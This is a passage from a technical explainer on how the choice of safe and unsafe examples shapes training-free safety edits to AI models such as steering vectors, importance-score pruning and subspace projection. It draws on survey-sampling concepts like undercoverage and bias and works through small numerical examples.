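# How the choice of safe and unsafe examples shapes training-free safety edits

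## What a training-free safety edit is, and why its examples are a sample

A training-free safety edit is a change to an AI model's inner workings that is meant to make it safer. Engineers compute the change from examples, without training the model again. The examples are mostly requests, some harmful, such as a request for help with a bomb, and some harmless, such as a question about baking bread. Engineers run both kinds through the model, compare its internal responses, and change the parts that respond most differently. The collection of examples is called the contrast set; papers also call it a "calibration set", "identification dataset" or "steering set". It often holds only a few hundred items, while the edited model may receive millions of requests that are not in it.

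### Weights, activations and refusal

A language model uses arithmetic, carried out in a series of layers, to predict the next word of a text. Training sets the model's weights, which number in the billions in most models and stay the same whatever the user types. The model also computes numbers called activations, which it works out anew for each text. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from one word to another, and an MLP block, which processes each word separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which goes on to the next layer. An engineer can read that total at any layer as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, or as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

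Refusal means that the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to do this, and *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes safety alignment as shaping a model's behaviour so that it refuses or redirects unsafe requests. A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. An edit that makes refusal more likely for all requests reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal.

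### Between fine-tuning and filters

Fine-tuning is the usual way to change how a finished model behaves. Developers collect examples of good answers, measure how far the model's answers fall short, calculate which small change to each weight would narrow the gap (the gradient), apply it, and repeat the process many times. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three drawbacks: fine-tuning can overwrite what the model already knew, it takes a lot of data and computing, and it requires access to the model's weights, which some owners keep private.

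Filters inspect the text that goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model. *Safety Context Injection* uses a separate checker that reads each query first, refuses the plainly dangerous ones, and forwards the rest with a note about safety. Such a filter works even on a closed model, whereas a training-free edit requires access to the weights or at least the activations. The edit changes the model from the inside, as fine-tuning does, but instead of making many small corrections, the engineer records activations, does one calculation and applies the result.

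The term "training-free" has no settled meaning. Pan and colleagues use it mainly for methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, including prompts, filters and corrections to finished answers. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), a paper on image generators, likewise classes direct changes to weights as training-based. But *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) both present methods that change weights and call them training-free, because they compute the change with a formula instead of gradient descent. This wider meaning is better for questions about the examples, because a rewritten weight and a shifted activation both inherit any flaws in the contrast set used to produce them.

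They differ in other ways. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, picture the weights as a landscape of possible behaviour and the activations as the path that the model takes through it on a given occasion. A weight edit reshapes the landscape. Steering, the common name for shifting activations at run time, deflects the path: while the model is answering, the software adds a steering vector, a fixed direction in activation space, at one or more layers. Switch the addition off and the original model is back. (Anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can undo a weight edit too, though it is clumsier to do so from one request to the next.)

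Steering requires intervening in every run of the model, but the software that serves models at speed expects a fixed sequence of operations. This is one reason Sun and colleagues turn steering vectors into weight edits. They use the vector to find which attention heads and neurons, the small working parts inside the two blocks, already push in its direction or against it, and then strengthen or weaken those parts. The edited model runs like any ordinary model. Liang and colleagues address a different problem, which is that models with good guardrails in English are often much less safe in languages with little training data. They recompute the weights that feed a small set of neurons so that harmful requests in those languages produce activations closer to the ones that English requests produce.

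### The edit as an estimate

The simplest edit shows best why the examples matter so much. Take *n* harmful prompts *x* and *m* harmless prompts *z*, write *h* for the activation that a prompt produces at some chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v̂ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(zⱼ)

This is the difference of means, and many steering vectors are nothing more. With other prompts the averages come out differently, and so does v̂. But no engineer cares about those particular prompts. The quantity of interest is the same difference taken over all the harmful and harmless requests on which the edit should work:

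v = E[h(x)] − E[h(z)]

where E stands for the average over that whole population. In the language of statistics v̂ is an estimate, and v is what it estimates.

The distinction between a true average and its estimate from a sample is already present in the mathematics of steering, although papers seldom discuss it at length. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) contains a theorem about pairs of activations, h₊ from a text that shows the wanted behaviour and h₋ from one that does not. The theorem gives the single vector v that, when added to h₋, minimises the average squared distance to h₊. Setting the derivative 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋] to zero gives v = E[h₊ − h₋], where the expectation is over the full distribution of pairs. Nobody has the full distribution, so researchers average over the pairs they have. Similarly, Sun and colleagues score how much each component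 matters to the behaviour, and define this importance score using the component's average input over the whole input distribution. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) defines both versions explicitly, with a "population response" for how far steering one attention head moves another, and a "plug-in estimator" that replaces the true averages with sample averages.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also provides direct evidence that the vector depends on the sample. For each of several behaviours, it compares the direction of a reference vector computed from 500 pairs of activations with the directions of vectors computed from smaller random subsets. Agreement generally rose with the size of the subset, faster for some behaviours than for others. However, this comparison can't detect a bias shared by all 500 pairs, because the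 subsets would have the same bias and their vectors would still agree closely with the reference.

Weight edits are also estimated from examples, and often require estimating many more numbers at once. Liang and colleagues note that they have few examples relative to the number of weights they can change, so an unrestricted solution can fit the noise in the examples. They therefore restrict the change to a small number of directions.

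### The survey chain

Survey researchers have studied for decades how to generalize from a few cases to many, and the total survey error framework is their account of what can go wrong. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, give the example of estimating the share of US adults who have no health insurance. The target population is all US adults. Nobody has a perfect list of them, so the researcher uses a sampling frame, which is the best list available, perhaps of telephone numbers. The researcher then draws a sample from the frame, collects an answer from each person in it, and calculates an estimate from the answers.

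Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, divide the framework into two branches. Representation concerns who is in the data. The frame may miss part of the population (undercoverage), the draw may favour some people over others by chance or by design, some of those chosen will not take part, and any later reweighting can add errors. Measurement concerns what the data say about each person: whether the question captures the concept, whether people answer truthfully, and whether their answers are coded correctly. Errors at any of these points can be random, so that they tend to average out, or systematic, producing a bias that remains however many people the researcher adds.

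Eckman and colleagues argue that people who build AI systems should borrow from this body of work. They point out that labelling data is a lot like filling in a web survey, because in both a person reads a prompt and picks an answer from a list. Both need accurate answers from the right mix of people. Handing out the insurance survey in doctors' waiting rooms would reach too many insured adults. Similarly, an annoyed cyclist may be more willing than most people to label photographs of cars in bike lanes, and also quicker to see a violation.

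Much of the paper consists of hypotheses that still need testing, but it includes direct evidence from one experiment on tweets. Some labellers judged hate speech and offensive language on separate screens, while others judged both on one screen. Those who used separate screens flagged more of each, as survey research on question formats would predict, and models trained on their labels did better on several measures.

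They focus mostly on the people who label, and on models that learn by training. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, apply the framework to the data themselves. They treat the training set as a sample from a population of cases, the labels as imperfect measurements, and the trained model's parameters as estimates. Extending this view to training-free edits is a small further inference, since an edited weight is also a parameter computed from a sample, only by a different calculation.

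### One edit, link by link

Suppose a team wants a chat model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. The team takes 128 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of requests meant to draw out unsafe answers, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports these same numbers and sources, with another 32 prompts of each kind for validation.

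| Link | Insurance survey | Safety edit |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | All US adults | All harmful and harmless requests on which the edit should work |
| Sampling frame | A list of telephone numbers | AdvBench and Alpaca |
| Sample | The adults whom the researcher selects | The 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts |
| Measured label | "Insured" or "not insured" | "Harmful" or "harmless", with the activations that each prompt produces |
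| Estimate | The share without insurance | The steering vector, or the new values of the weights |

A team that edits representations needs two sampling frames, one for safe requests and one for unsafe ones, and a gap in either affects the difference computed from the two samples. If the team's users write in Bengali and the collections are in English, the frames are flawed before anyone draws a prompt. A second random draw of 128 prompts from AdvBench would give a slightly different vector because of ordinary sampling error, whereas hand-picking the most lurid requests would introduce bias. Nonresponse has no exact counterpart, since prompts cannot decline to take part, but a team that discards awkward prompts after looking at them does something similar.

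Each example involves two measurements, a label and an activation. In this example, the team labeled prompts harmful because they came from AdvBench, without judging each one, and informed people might disagree about some of them. The activation comes from the model and reflects everything about a prompt, including its length, topic and tone. So the difference between the two averages may reflect much besides harm. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines error loosely enough to cover this case. Where "truth" is not the right word, error is the distance between the data and what somebody intended to capture.

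### Where the analogy gives way

Researchers judge a survey estimate by how close it comes to a quantity they can name in advance, such as a proportion or a mean, but they judge a safety edit by how the model behaves afterwards. Sun and colleagues measure how often the model refuses disguised harmful requests and how well it still does on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense. Liang and colleagues give each model 313 harmful requests in each of several languages and count the unsafe answers. On one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, their edit reduced the count from 6 to 0 in English and from 179 to 144 in Bengali, but raised it from 109 to 115 in Hebrew.

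The strength of the edit, the layers it changes and the model's later computations all influence how the estimate affects those counts. The theorem on paired activations identifies the vector with the smallest squared distance, which may not be the one that produces the best refusals. An accurate estimate can therefore make a poor edit, and a vector that is somewhat off may still push the model far enough to refuse. An error in the sample matters to safety only as far as it changes the model's behavior, which has to be measured separately. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) finds that work on steering has mostly focused on constructing the signals and has left open how to test their reliability in use.

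Some statisticians doubt the framework's wider use because survey errors are hard to translate into machine learning. Puts and colleagues cite this objection and largely accept it, adding that each error is also hard to quantify. For safety edits, then, the chain is more useful for showing where to look for errors than for measuring them.

The population is also awkward because it includes requests that have not been written yet, some of them from people who will be trying to get around the safety edit. Puts and colleagues use an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, in which a machine makes bolts and a worker packs them in boxes of a hundred. One can ask how many bolts in a particular box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. Official statistics is mostly concerned with the first question. Machine learning, including safety editing, is concerned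 with the second because it has to handle future cases. The meaning of "population" is also unsettled. Eckman and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether it should mean the people who use a model or the people it affects.

The team's 64 validation prompts come from AdvBench and Alpaca, like the 256 before them. They can expose a vector that fails on more requests of the same sort, but they don't test any kind of request that is missing from both collections.

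## How safe and unsafe examples select the parameters to change

A gap in AdvBench or Alpaca affects the model only through the method used to turn examples into an edit, and there are several such methods. Some score every weight on unsafe examples and again on safe ones, then change the weights whose unsafe score is highest relative to the safe one. Others list the weights that matter most for harmful requests, then remove from that list any that ordinary tasks also need. A third kind identifies directions in activation space instead of individual weights.

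### Ratios of importance scores

CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture and a caption match. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers that the model can compare. Many image generators, and chatbots that accept pictures, contain an encoder of this type. CLIP doesn't answer requests, so it can't refuse them. *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a safe model as one that gives the highest score to a safe picture or caption, whether the query is safe or unsafe.

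Unsafe Weights Manipulation (UWM), which D'Incà and colleagues presented at the WACV conference in 2026, takes its contrast set from ViSU, a dataset with about 159,000 training items. Each item contains a safe caption with a matching picture, and an unsafe version of the caption with its own matching picture. D'Incà and colleagues draw 400 items at random for each of 20 unsafe concepts, such as violence, nudity, theft and drug use, so theft counts as much as violence in the calculation, however often each turns up in practice. UWM edits the two encoders separately, using only pictures for the image encoder and only captions for the text encoder.

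Next, every weight gets a score. Write θᵢⱼ for the weight that connects node i in one layer to node j in the next, zᵢ for the activation at node i, and N_in and N_out for the number of nodes on each side. The score measures how much information flows through the two nodes that the weight connects:

φᵢⱼ = [ (1/N_in) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖·|θᵢⱼ| ] × [ (1/N_out) Σⱼ ‖zᵢ‖·|θᵢⱼ| ]

The left bracket averages what arrives at node j, and the right bracket averages what node i sends out. The weights are the same for every input, so the examples affect the score only through the activations. UWM then divides by a standard deviation and averages over the examples in each class:

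Φ_unsafe = (1/|D_u|) Σ φᵢⱼ / σ(zᵢ), summed over the unsafe examples D_u

with Φ_safe defined in the same way over the safe ones. Here σ(zᵢ) is the standard deviation of node i's activation within the class. D'Incà and colleagues reason that the less the activation varies, the more reliable the estimate of importance. But the variation depends on the examples as well as the model. If the unsafe pictures were near-copies of one another, σ would be small and the unsafe scores would be large, so a narrow contrast set would pass for a reliable one. (That follows from the formula, not from an experiment.)

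The method selects weights by the ratio Φ_unsafe / Φ_safe, which is high when a weight matters more for unsafe content than for safe content. The right bracket equals ‖zᵢ‖ times the average size of the weights leaving node i, and that average cancels in the ratio because it is the same for both classes. The size of θᵢⱼ remains only as one term among many in the left bracket. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how the activations differ between the two classes, and therefore on which examples are chosen. For the text encoder, D'Incà and colleagues multiply the ratio by |θᵢⱼ|, which gives the weight's own size some influence again and improved the safety scores. The supplement to *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* reports that the same step in the image encoder reduced the model's accuracy at finding the right caption to zero.

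The published account of the selection step contradicts itself. The printed rule changes a weight if its score, divided by the sum of all scores in its layer, is at least 1 − τ. With the setting that D'Incà and colleagues use, τ = 0.02, a single weight would have to hold 98% of the layer's total, so the rule would almost never select anything. The prose beside it describes something else: take the smallest set of weights that together hold at least a share τ of the total. In practice that means starting from the highest score and working down until the sum reaches 2%. The prose is the version to follow. In the supplement, the safety scores climb steadily as τ rises from 0.0005 to 0.03, which could hardly happen if the bar stood between 97% and 99.95% the whole way. (The formula would agree with the prose if its left side were a running total counted up from the lowest score, and perhaps that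 is what they meant.)

On this reading, the examples also influence how many weights UWM changes. If a few weights have very high ratios, those few are enough to reach 2% of the total, but if the ratios are all similar, it takes nearly 2% of the layer's weights.

UWM multiplies each selected weight by α = −1, whereas ordinary pruning would remove the weight by setting it to zero. Flipping the sign moves the weight twice as far as pruning would, so it subtracts from a node what it used to add. When D'Incà and colleagues moved α from −1 towards 1, both accuracy and the unsafe behaviour returned. They chose α, τ and the layers to edit by comparing settings on a held-out validation set, so a second set of examples also shapes the edit.

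In the test, the model makes four choices on each ViSU item. It chooses between the safe and unsafe picture for each caption, and between the safe and unsafe caption for each picture. The group safety score is the percentage of items on which all four choices are safe. To see what else the edit damaged, D'Incà and colleagues measure how often the model classifies pictures correctly without task-specific training (zero-shot accuracy), averaged over 17 datasets. Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on ViSU.

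| Model | Group safety score | Safe picture for an unsafe caption | Safe picture for a safe caption | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.2% | 5.2% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| CLIP with UWM | 4.5% | 11.7% | 71.2% | 61.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 6.4% | 19.0% | 50.1% | 54.2% |

UWM lowers accuracy by 11.4 points and Safe-CLIP lowers it by 18.5. Safe-CLIP is safer on unsafe queries, but it chooses the unsafe picture for about half of the safe captions. Two gradient-based pruning methods that D'Incà and colleagues built for comparison did worse than UWM on both the group score (1.6% and 1.8%) and accuracy (43.3% and 56.3%). UWM therefore arguably has the best balance of safety and accuracy among these models, though it is not the safest.

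A model that chose at random would get all four choices right on 6.25% of items, a higher group score than the edited CLIP's and about the same as Safe-CLIP's. The scores are so low because an unsafe picture matches an unsafe caption better than a safe picture does, so the model has to prefer the worse match to pass. An edit could therefore raise the group score just by making the model's choices more random. UWM probably didn't do this, because the share of items with safe choices for both *safe* queries stayed at about 68%, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. For Safe-CLIP that share fell to 45.9%.

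UWM also raised the group score on five other models, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. When D'Incà and colleagues edited the image encoder inside LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, the share of its descriptions of unsafe images that were themselves unsafe fell from 31.7% to 21.9%. Fine-tuning may now reduce zero-shot accuracy less than Safe-CLIP's results suggest. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) moves each unsafe concept to the nearest safe one instead of a fixed target, and recovers up to 8.0% in zero-shot accuracy over earlier methods, although its figures are not directly comparable with UWM's.

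Other random draws of the contrast set changed UWM's group score by only about 0.1 points, but all the draws and the test items came from ViSU.

UWM adapts its score from Multiflow, a method for making models of this type smaller. *Prune Once* (2026) explains that Multiflow avoids task-specific examples because they make the pruned model worse at other tasks. UWM relies on this sensitivity to the examples, since it can find unsafe weights only because the scores change with the examples. But an accidental difference between the safe and unsafe examples also changes the scores.

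### Top-scoring weights, minus those that ordinary tasks need

Engineers who prune a model for speed discard the weights with the lowest importance scores. Safety researchers use two of the same scoring methods, Wanda and SNIP, to find the weights with the highest scores.

Wanda, which *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the input it receives:

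Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, the reverse of UWM's index order. In the notation of *MaZO* (2025), X is a table with one column for each input and one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in every example. The norm ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares in column j. The examples contribute only this one number per input. For a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, that makes 4,000 numbers, while |W| contains 16 million that don't depend on the examples. A longer example adds more rows to X, so it has more influence on the norms.

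Wanda works well for pruning because a few inputs in a language model are consistently much larger than the rest, and the norm protects the weights attached to them, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains. Because these inputs are large on every text, including harmful requests, a list of the top-scoring weights for harmful requests is likely to include many that the model needs for everything. Some researchers still use such a list directly. For example, *ConceptPrune* (2024) removes the top-scoring weights in each row of a matrix to erase a concept from an image generator.

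SNIP measures importance by the effect on the model's loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the answer that a researcher has supplied:

S = |θ · ∂L/∂θ|

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) devised the score in *SNIP* to prune a network before training it. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) derives it by multiplying each weight θ by a switch c, which is 1 when the weight is intact and 0 when it is removed. The derivative of the loss with respect to c, taken at c = 1, equals the weight times its gradient. This approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. SNIP therefore needs a gradient to score the weights, but doesn't use it to train the model.

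With SNIP, the prompt determines the activations, as with Wanda, and the answer determines the loss. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, describe how safety researchers use both scores. They take 128 harmful requests, pair each with a short refusal, and define the safety region as the top q% of weights in each matrix. Because the answers are refusals, a high score marks a weight that helps the model to refuse. Researchers mostly want to identify these weights so that they can protect them during later fine-tuning. In UWM, a high score marks a weight to change. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on what the researcher pairs with the harmful request, as well as on the request itself.

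A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so the safety region overlaps with the weights that the model uses for ordinary work. To separate the two, researchers run the same scoring on ordinary instructions. Li and colleagues use a cleaned version of Alpaca, from which a filter for sensitive phrases has taken out the safety-related items. They take the top p% of weights for these instructions and subtract:

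R_isolated = R_safety − R_ordinary

In one setting, q is 1 and p is 2, so any weight in the top 2% for ordinary instructions leaves the list, whatever its safety score. Subtraction therefore removes a weight just inside the top 2% but keeps one just outside it. A ratio has no such cutoff, but it ignores scale, so a weight with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 ranks the same as one with scores of 2 and 1.

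Researchers still disagree about whether the resulting list is useful in practice. Li and colleagues cite two teams that preserved a model's safety by freezing such regions during fine-tuning. They also cite the team that first used SNIP and Wanda in this way, which found that freezing did not help against fine-tuning attacks.

### Examples that the model supplies

Harmful prompts from a public dataset may not suit the model that an engineer wants to edit. If the model already refuses a prompt, its activations reveal little about the weights behind a harmful answer. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, avoid this problem by collecting the model's own answers. (A "ticket" is a small network inside a larger one, after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large networks contain small ones that can do the work alone.)

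The pruning method starts by collecting the model's answers to a varied set of prompts, cutting each answer off at 50 tokens. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labels the answers as safe or unsafe, and a list of stock phrases such as "I cannot" catches refusals that the classifier has mislabelled. An algorithm then sorts the safe and unsafe answers separately into 32 clusters each, based on similarity, and picks representatives. The labels now apply to answers instead of prompts, and the examples come only from this model's answers to these prompts. Clustering also changes the mix of examples, because a rare kind of unsafe answer with its own cluster may count as much as a common kind. Survey researchers who interview equal numbers of people in a small region and a large one would normally correct for this afterwards with weights, but the pruning method has no such step.

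Si and colleagues compute Wanda scores from the tokens of the answer only, because that is where unsafe behaviour occurs. The fixed length keeps long answers from dominating. They then form a ratio much like UWM's:

I = S′_unsafe / (S′_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since |W| appears above and below the line, it cancels apart from ε, and all the weights attached to one input get practically the same ratio. So the step from plain Wanda to a ratio of Wanda scores hands nearly the whole decision to the examples. The formula as printed actually goes further. It adds up the size of each token's whole activation vector, where the original Wanda has a separate total for each input. Every weight in a matrix would then have practically the same ratio, which would leave almost nothing to rank, so the method presumably uses the original totals.

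The remaining steps decide where to prune. Si and colleagues put the ratios within each component of the model (one weight matrix in one layer) on a common scale and add up the highest ones. They remove 10% of the weights in the component with the largest sum, recompute everything on the altered model, and repeat until at least 3% of the weights are gone. A slower version, beam search, follows five candidates at once and prefers those that still predict safe validation texts well but predict unsafe ones badly. (The printed objective has the sign the wrong way round for this.)

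On Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, beam search reduced the share of unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.17%. But over-refusal, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused, doubled from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the quality of ordinary answers fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Removing 3% of the weights in a single pass instead left 11.2% of answers unsafe and lowered quality to 2.70. The tradeoff was better on two larger Mistral models, where unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.33% and from 15.8% to 3.83%, while over-refusal rose by about eight percentage points on each.

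Llama Guard 4 both labelled the contrast set and judged the results, which weakens the evidence somewhat. It catches 69% of unsafe content on Meta's own test data. If it misses a type of harm, the contrast set will contain no correctly labelled examples of that type, and the evaluation won't count those failures either. Si and colleagues checked it against another model, GPT5-mini, and the two agreed on 84% of cases. This is reassuring about the overall level of unsafe answers, but not about harms that both models miss.

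They also varied the length at which the recorded answers were cut off, and this changed the edit. With 50 tokens, 2.17% of the edited model's answers were unsafe, compared with 5.33% with 25 tokens and 3.83% with 100. They suggest that short answers give too little context to show the problem, while long ones go off topic.

All the pruning was in the output projection of the attention block and the second layer of the MLP block. In a transformer, these matrices write each block's result into the residual stream. UWM edits the same types of matrix, chosen by trial and error: the output projection in the text encoder and the second MLP layer in the image encoder.

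### Directions and subspaces

A steering vector doesn't select weights. If it is a difference of means, every example in a class counts equally. Replacing one of n harmful prompts, x, with another, x′, moves the vector by (h(x′) − h(x))/n, where h is again the activation that a prompt produces. With 128 harmful prompts, a single replacement moves it by 1/128 of the distance between the two activations. Replacements that move the vector in the same direction add up, and a systematic gap in the frame has the same effect as many such replacements.

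*Unraveling Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a similar edit that changes activations at run time. The edit reduced LLaVA-7B's rate of unsafe answers to inputs with pictures from 61.53% to as little as 3.15%.

An average can also hide things. Suppose that half of the harmful texts differ from the harmless ones in one way, and half in another. The difference of means blends the two into a single direction that may describe neither very well. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, look for several directions at once, which together span a subspace, and remove that subspace from the weights. Their method is called ProFS, for Projection Filter for Subspaces, and their test case is toxic language such as insults and obscenities. (DPO, direct preference optimization, is a common way to fine-tune a model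 on pairs of better and worse answers.)

The contrast set consists of N matched pairs of sentences. The non-toxic ones come from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and a controlled text generator called PPLM produced a toxic counterpart for each. At every layer to be edited, the method stacks the activations of the toxic sentences as the rows of a table X⁺ and those of the non-toxic sentences as the rows of X⁻, then subtracts:

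T⁰ = X⁺ − X⁻

Each row is the difference within one pair, and the average of the rows is the difference of means. ProFS keeps the whole table and continues in three steps.

1. *Centring.* Let μ be the average activation of the non-toxic sentences. Uppaal and colleagues found that μ mostly represents very common words and punctuation, which the model can't do without. They remove this direction from every row: T = T⁰(I − P_μ), where P_μ = μμᵀ/‖μ‖². When they skipped this step, the edited model wrote nonsense.
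2. *Singular value decomposition.* This standard technique finds the direction v₁ along which the rows of T are largest overall, then the largest direction v₂ at right angles to it, and so on. ProFS keeps the first k and combines them into P_toxic = Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ. The sign of a row has no effect on the result, which becomes important when some labels are wrong.
3. *Projection.* The new weights are W_edited = (I − P_toxic)W, where W is the second matrix of the MLP block. After that, the block can no longer write anything along the k directions, though the attention block still can.

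Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a factor model, which assumes that each activation is a sum of a few hidden parts. For pair i:

xᵢ⁺ = aᵢ⁺μ + Bfᵢ + B̃f̃ᵢ + uᵢ⁺

xᵢ⁻ = aᵢ⁻μ + B̃f̃ᵢ + uᵢ⁻

The columns of B are toxic directions, and those of B̃ are directions for the context, such as the topic. The factors fᵢ and f̃ᵢ give the amount of each direction in the pair, and u is noise. Subtraction cancels the context part because both sentences share it. Centring then removes μ. This leaves (I − P_μ)Bfᵢ plus noise, so without noise the leading singular vectors would span the toxic subspace, except for any part along μ. With noise, the error in the estimated projection is at most C‖G‖/σ_k, where C is a constant for a given k, G contains the noise and σ_k measures the strength of the weakest of the k toxic directions in the data.

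The model also implies that the edit can remove only the kinds of toxic language that appear in the contrast set. If no pair contains a certain kind, its factor is zero in every row, and T holds no information about it. The context cancels only if both sentences in a pair share it. In this dataset, people wrote the non-toxic sentences and a machine generated the toxic ones, so anything typical of the machine's prose would remain after the subtraction along with the toxicity. These points are inferences from the equations, but Uppaal and colleagues did examine what their directions represent. In GPT-2, the first two singular vectors pointed mostly to swear words, but the third and fourth pointed to general topics such as politics. They set k = 2 for that model. With k = 4, the edit would have removed ordinary subject matter, and they warn that methods like theirs are highly sensitive to the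 choice of k.

With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced the toxicity of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, from 48.0% to 26.8%. DPO reached only 36.4% with 2,000 pairs. Uppaal and colleagues measured toxicity by giving the model prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations and scoring the output with a classifier. ProFS also did some damage to the model, raising its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, from 29.7 to 32.5. This is good evidence that a few hundred pairs are enough to locate offensive vocabulary, but little evidence that they are enough to locate dangerous advice in polite language.

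### Replacing two examples out of ten

A small case with invented numbers makes it possible to compare the methods. A layer has two weights. Weight A has size 0.6 and receives an input that is large when the text is about weapons. Weight B has size 0.5 and receives an input that is large when the text is about fraud. Each example produces one activation at each input:

| Example | Input to A | Input to B |
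|---|---|---|
| Harmful request about weapons | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful request about fraud | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless request | 1 | 1 |

The contrast set contains ten harmless requests and ten harmful ones, eight about weapons and two about fraud. Over the harmful requests, the Wanda norm is √(8·3² + 2·1²) = √74 ≈ 8.60 for A and √(8·1² + 2·4²) = √40 ≈ 6.32 for B. Over the harmless ones, it is √10 ≈ 3.16 for both. The harmful-to-harmless ratios are 2.72 for A and 2.00 for B, so an engineer who edits the top-ranked weight changes A. If the engineer replaces two of the weapons requests with requests about fraud, the harmful norms become √58 ≈ 7.62 for A and √70 ≈ 8.37 for B. The ratios become 2.41 and 2.65, so the engineer changes B instead.

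| Calculation | 8 weapons, 2 fraud | 6 weapons, 4 fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of Wanda scores (A, B) | 2.72, 2.00: selects A | 2.41, 2.65: selects B |
| Wanda score on harmful requests only (A, B) | 5.16, 3.16: selects A | 4.57, 4.18: selects A |
| Difference of means (A, B) | (1.6, 0.6) | (1.2, 1.2) |

The plain Wanda score still selects A after the replacement, because A is the larger weight whatever the examples are. The steering vector turns about 24 degrees towards fraud instead of jumping from one weight to the other. With the ratio, a change in the mix that a team might not notice means that the edit doesn't change the weapons weight.

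Replacing harmless requests can have the same effect. Suppose the engineer keeps the original eight and two harmful requests but replaces two of the ten harmless requests with questions about swords in a museum, which produce a 3 at A's input and a 1 at B's. The harmless norm for A rises to √(8·1² + 2·3²) = √26 ≈ 5.10, and A's ratio falls to 1.69. B's ratio is still 2.00, so the engineer changes B.

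## Sampling frames and the harms they leave out

With two fraud requests among ten harmful ones, an edit has some chance of finding the weight that responds to fraud. If the engineer's source contains no fraud, and all ten harmful requests are about weapons, then harmful and harmless requests produce the same activation at the fraud weight's input. The weight's ratio is then exactly 1, so an edit that ranks weights by ratio will miss it. Drawing another thousand requests from the same source would not change the ratio, because none of them would involve fraud.

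### Undercoverage and overcoverage

A gap like this is called undercoverage. Overcoverage means the frame includes items outside the target population, such as business numbers in a telephone list meant to reach private individuals. Both errors exist before anyone draws a sample, as Sen and colleagues point out, so a bigger sample won't correct either.

The classic example of undercoverage is a 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, which wrote to about 10 million people to predict that year's presidential election. It took their names from its own readership, telephone lists and club membership lists. Roughly 2.4 million people (24%) replied, and the magazine forecast a decisive victory for the Republican, Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, explain that poorer voters were much less likely to be on those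 lists. But they add that later research attributes most of the error to nonresponse, because so few people replied and those who strongly disliked Roosevelt were keener to do so. The poll is therefore only partly an example of undercoverage, though it does show that 2.4 million answers can give a worse forecast than a few thousand well-chosen ones.

### The size of the bias

The bias from undercoverage is easy to derive. Let *u* be the share of the target population that is missing from the frame, μ_C the average of the covered part and μ_U the average of the uncovered part. The true average is

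μ = (1 − u)μ_C + uμ_U

A researcher who samples perfectly from the frame will, on average, get μ_C. Subtracting one from the other gives

bias = μ_C − μ = u(μ_C − μ_U)

The bias is the uncovered share times the difference between the covered and uncovered averages. Suppose a telephone list covers 90% of adults, of whom 8% have no health insurance, while 28% of the adults not on the list have none. The true figure is 10%, but the list gives 8%, a bias of 0.1 × (8 − 28) = −2 percentage points. This bias does not depend on the sample size. A frame can leave out a third of the population without biasing the average if the missing third resembles the rest, while leaving out only 5% can bias it a lot if those people are very different.

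The same algebra applies to overcoverage. If a share *o* of the frame lies outside the target population and has the average μ_F, while the rest represents the target correctly, the bias is o(μ_F − μ).

The formula applies to each number in an activation separately, so the bias of an average activation is a vector. A steering vector computed as a difference of means depends on two sampling frames, and its error is the bias of the harmful average minus the bias of the harmless one. Part of this error may cancel if both frames are biased in the same way, for example because both contain only English, but not if only one is.

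### A small error on average, a total failure for one harm

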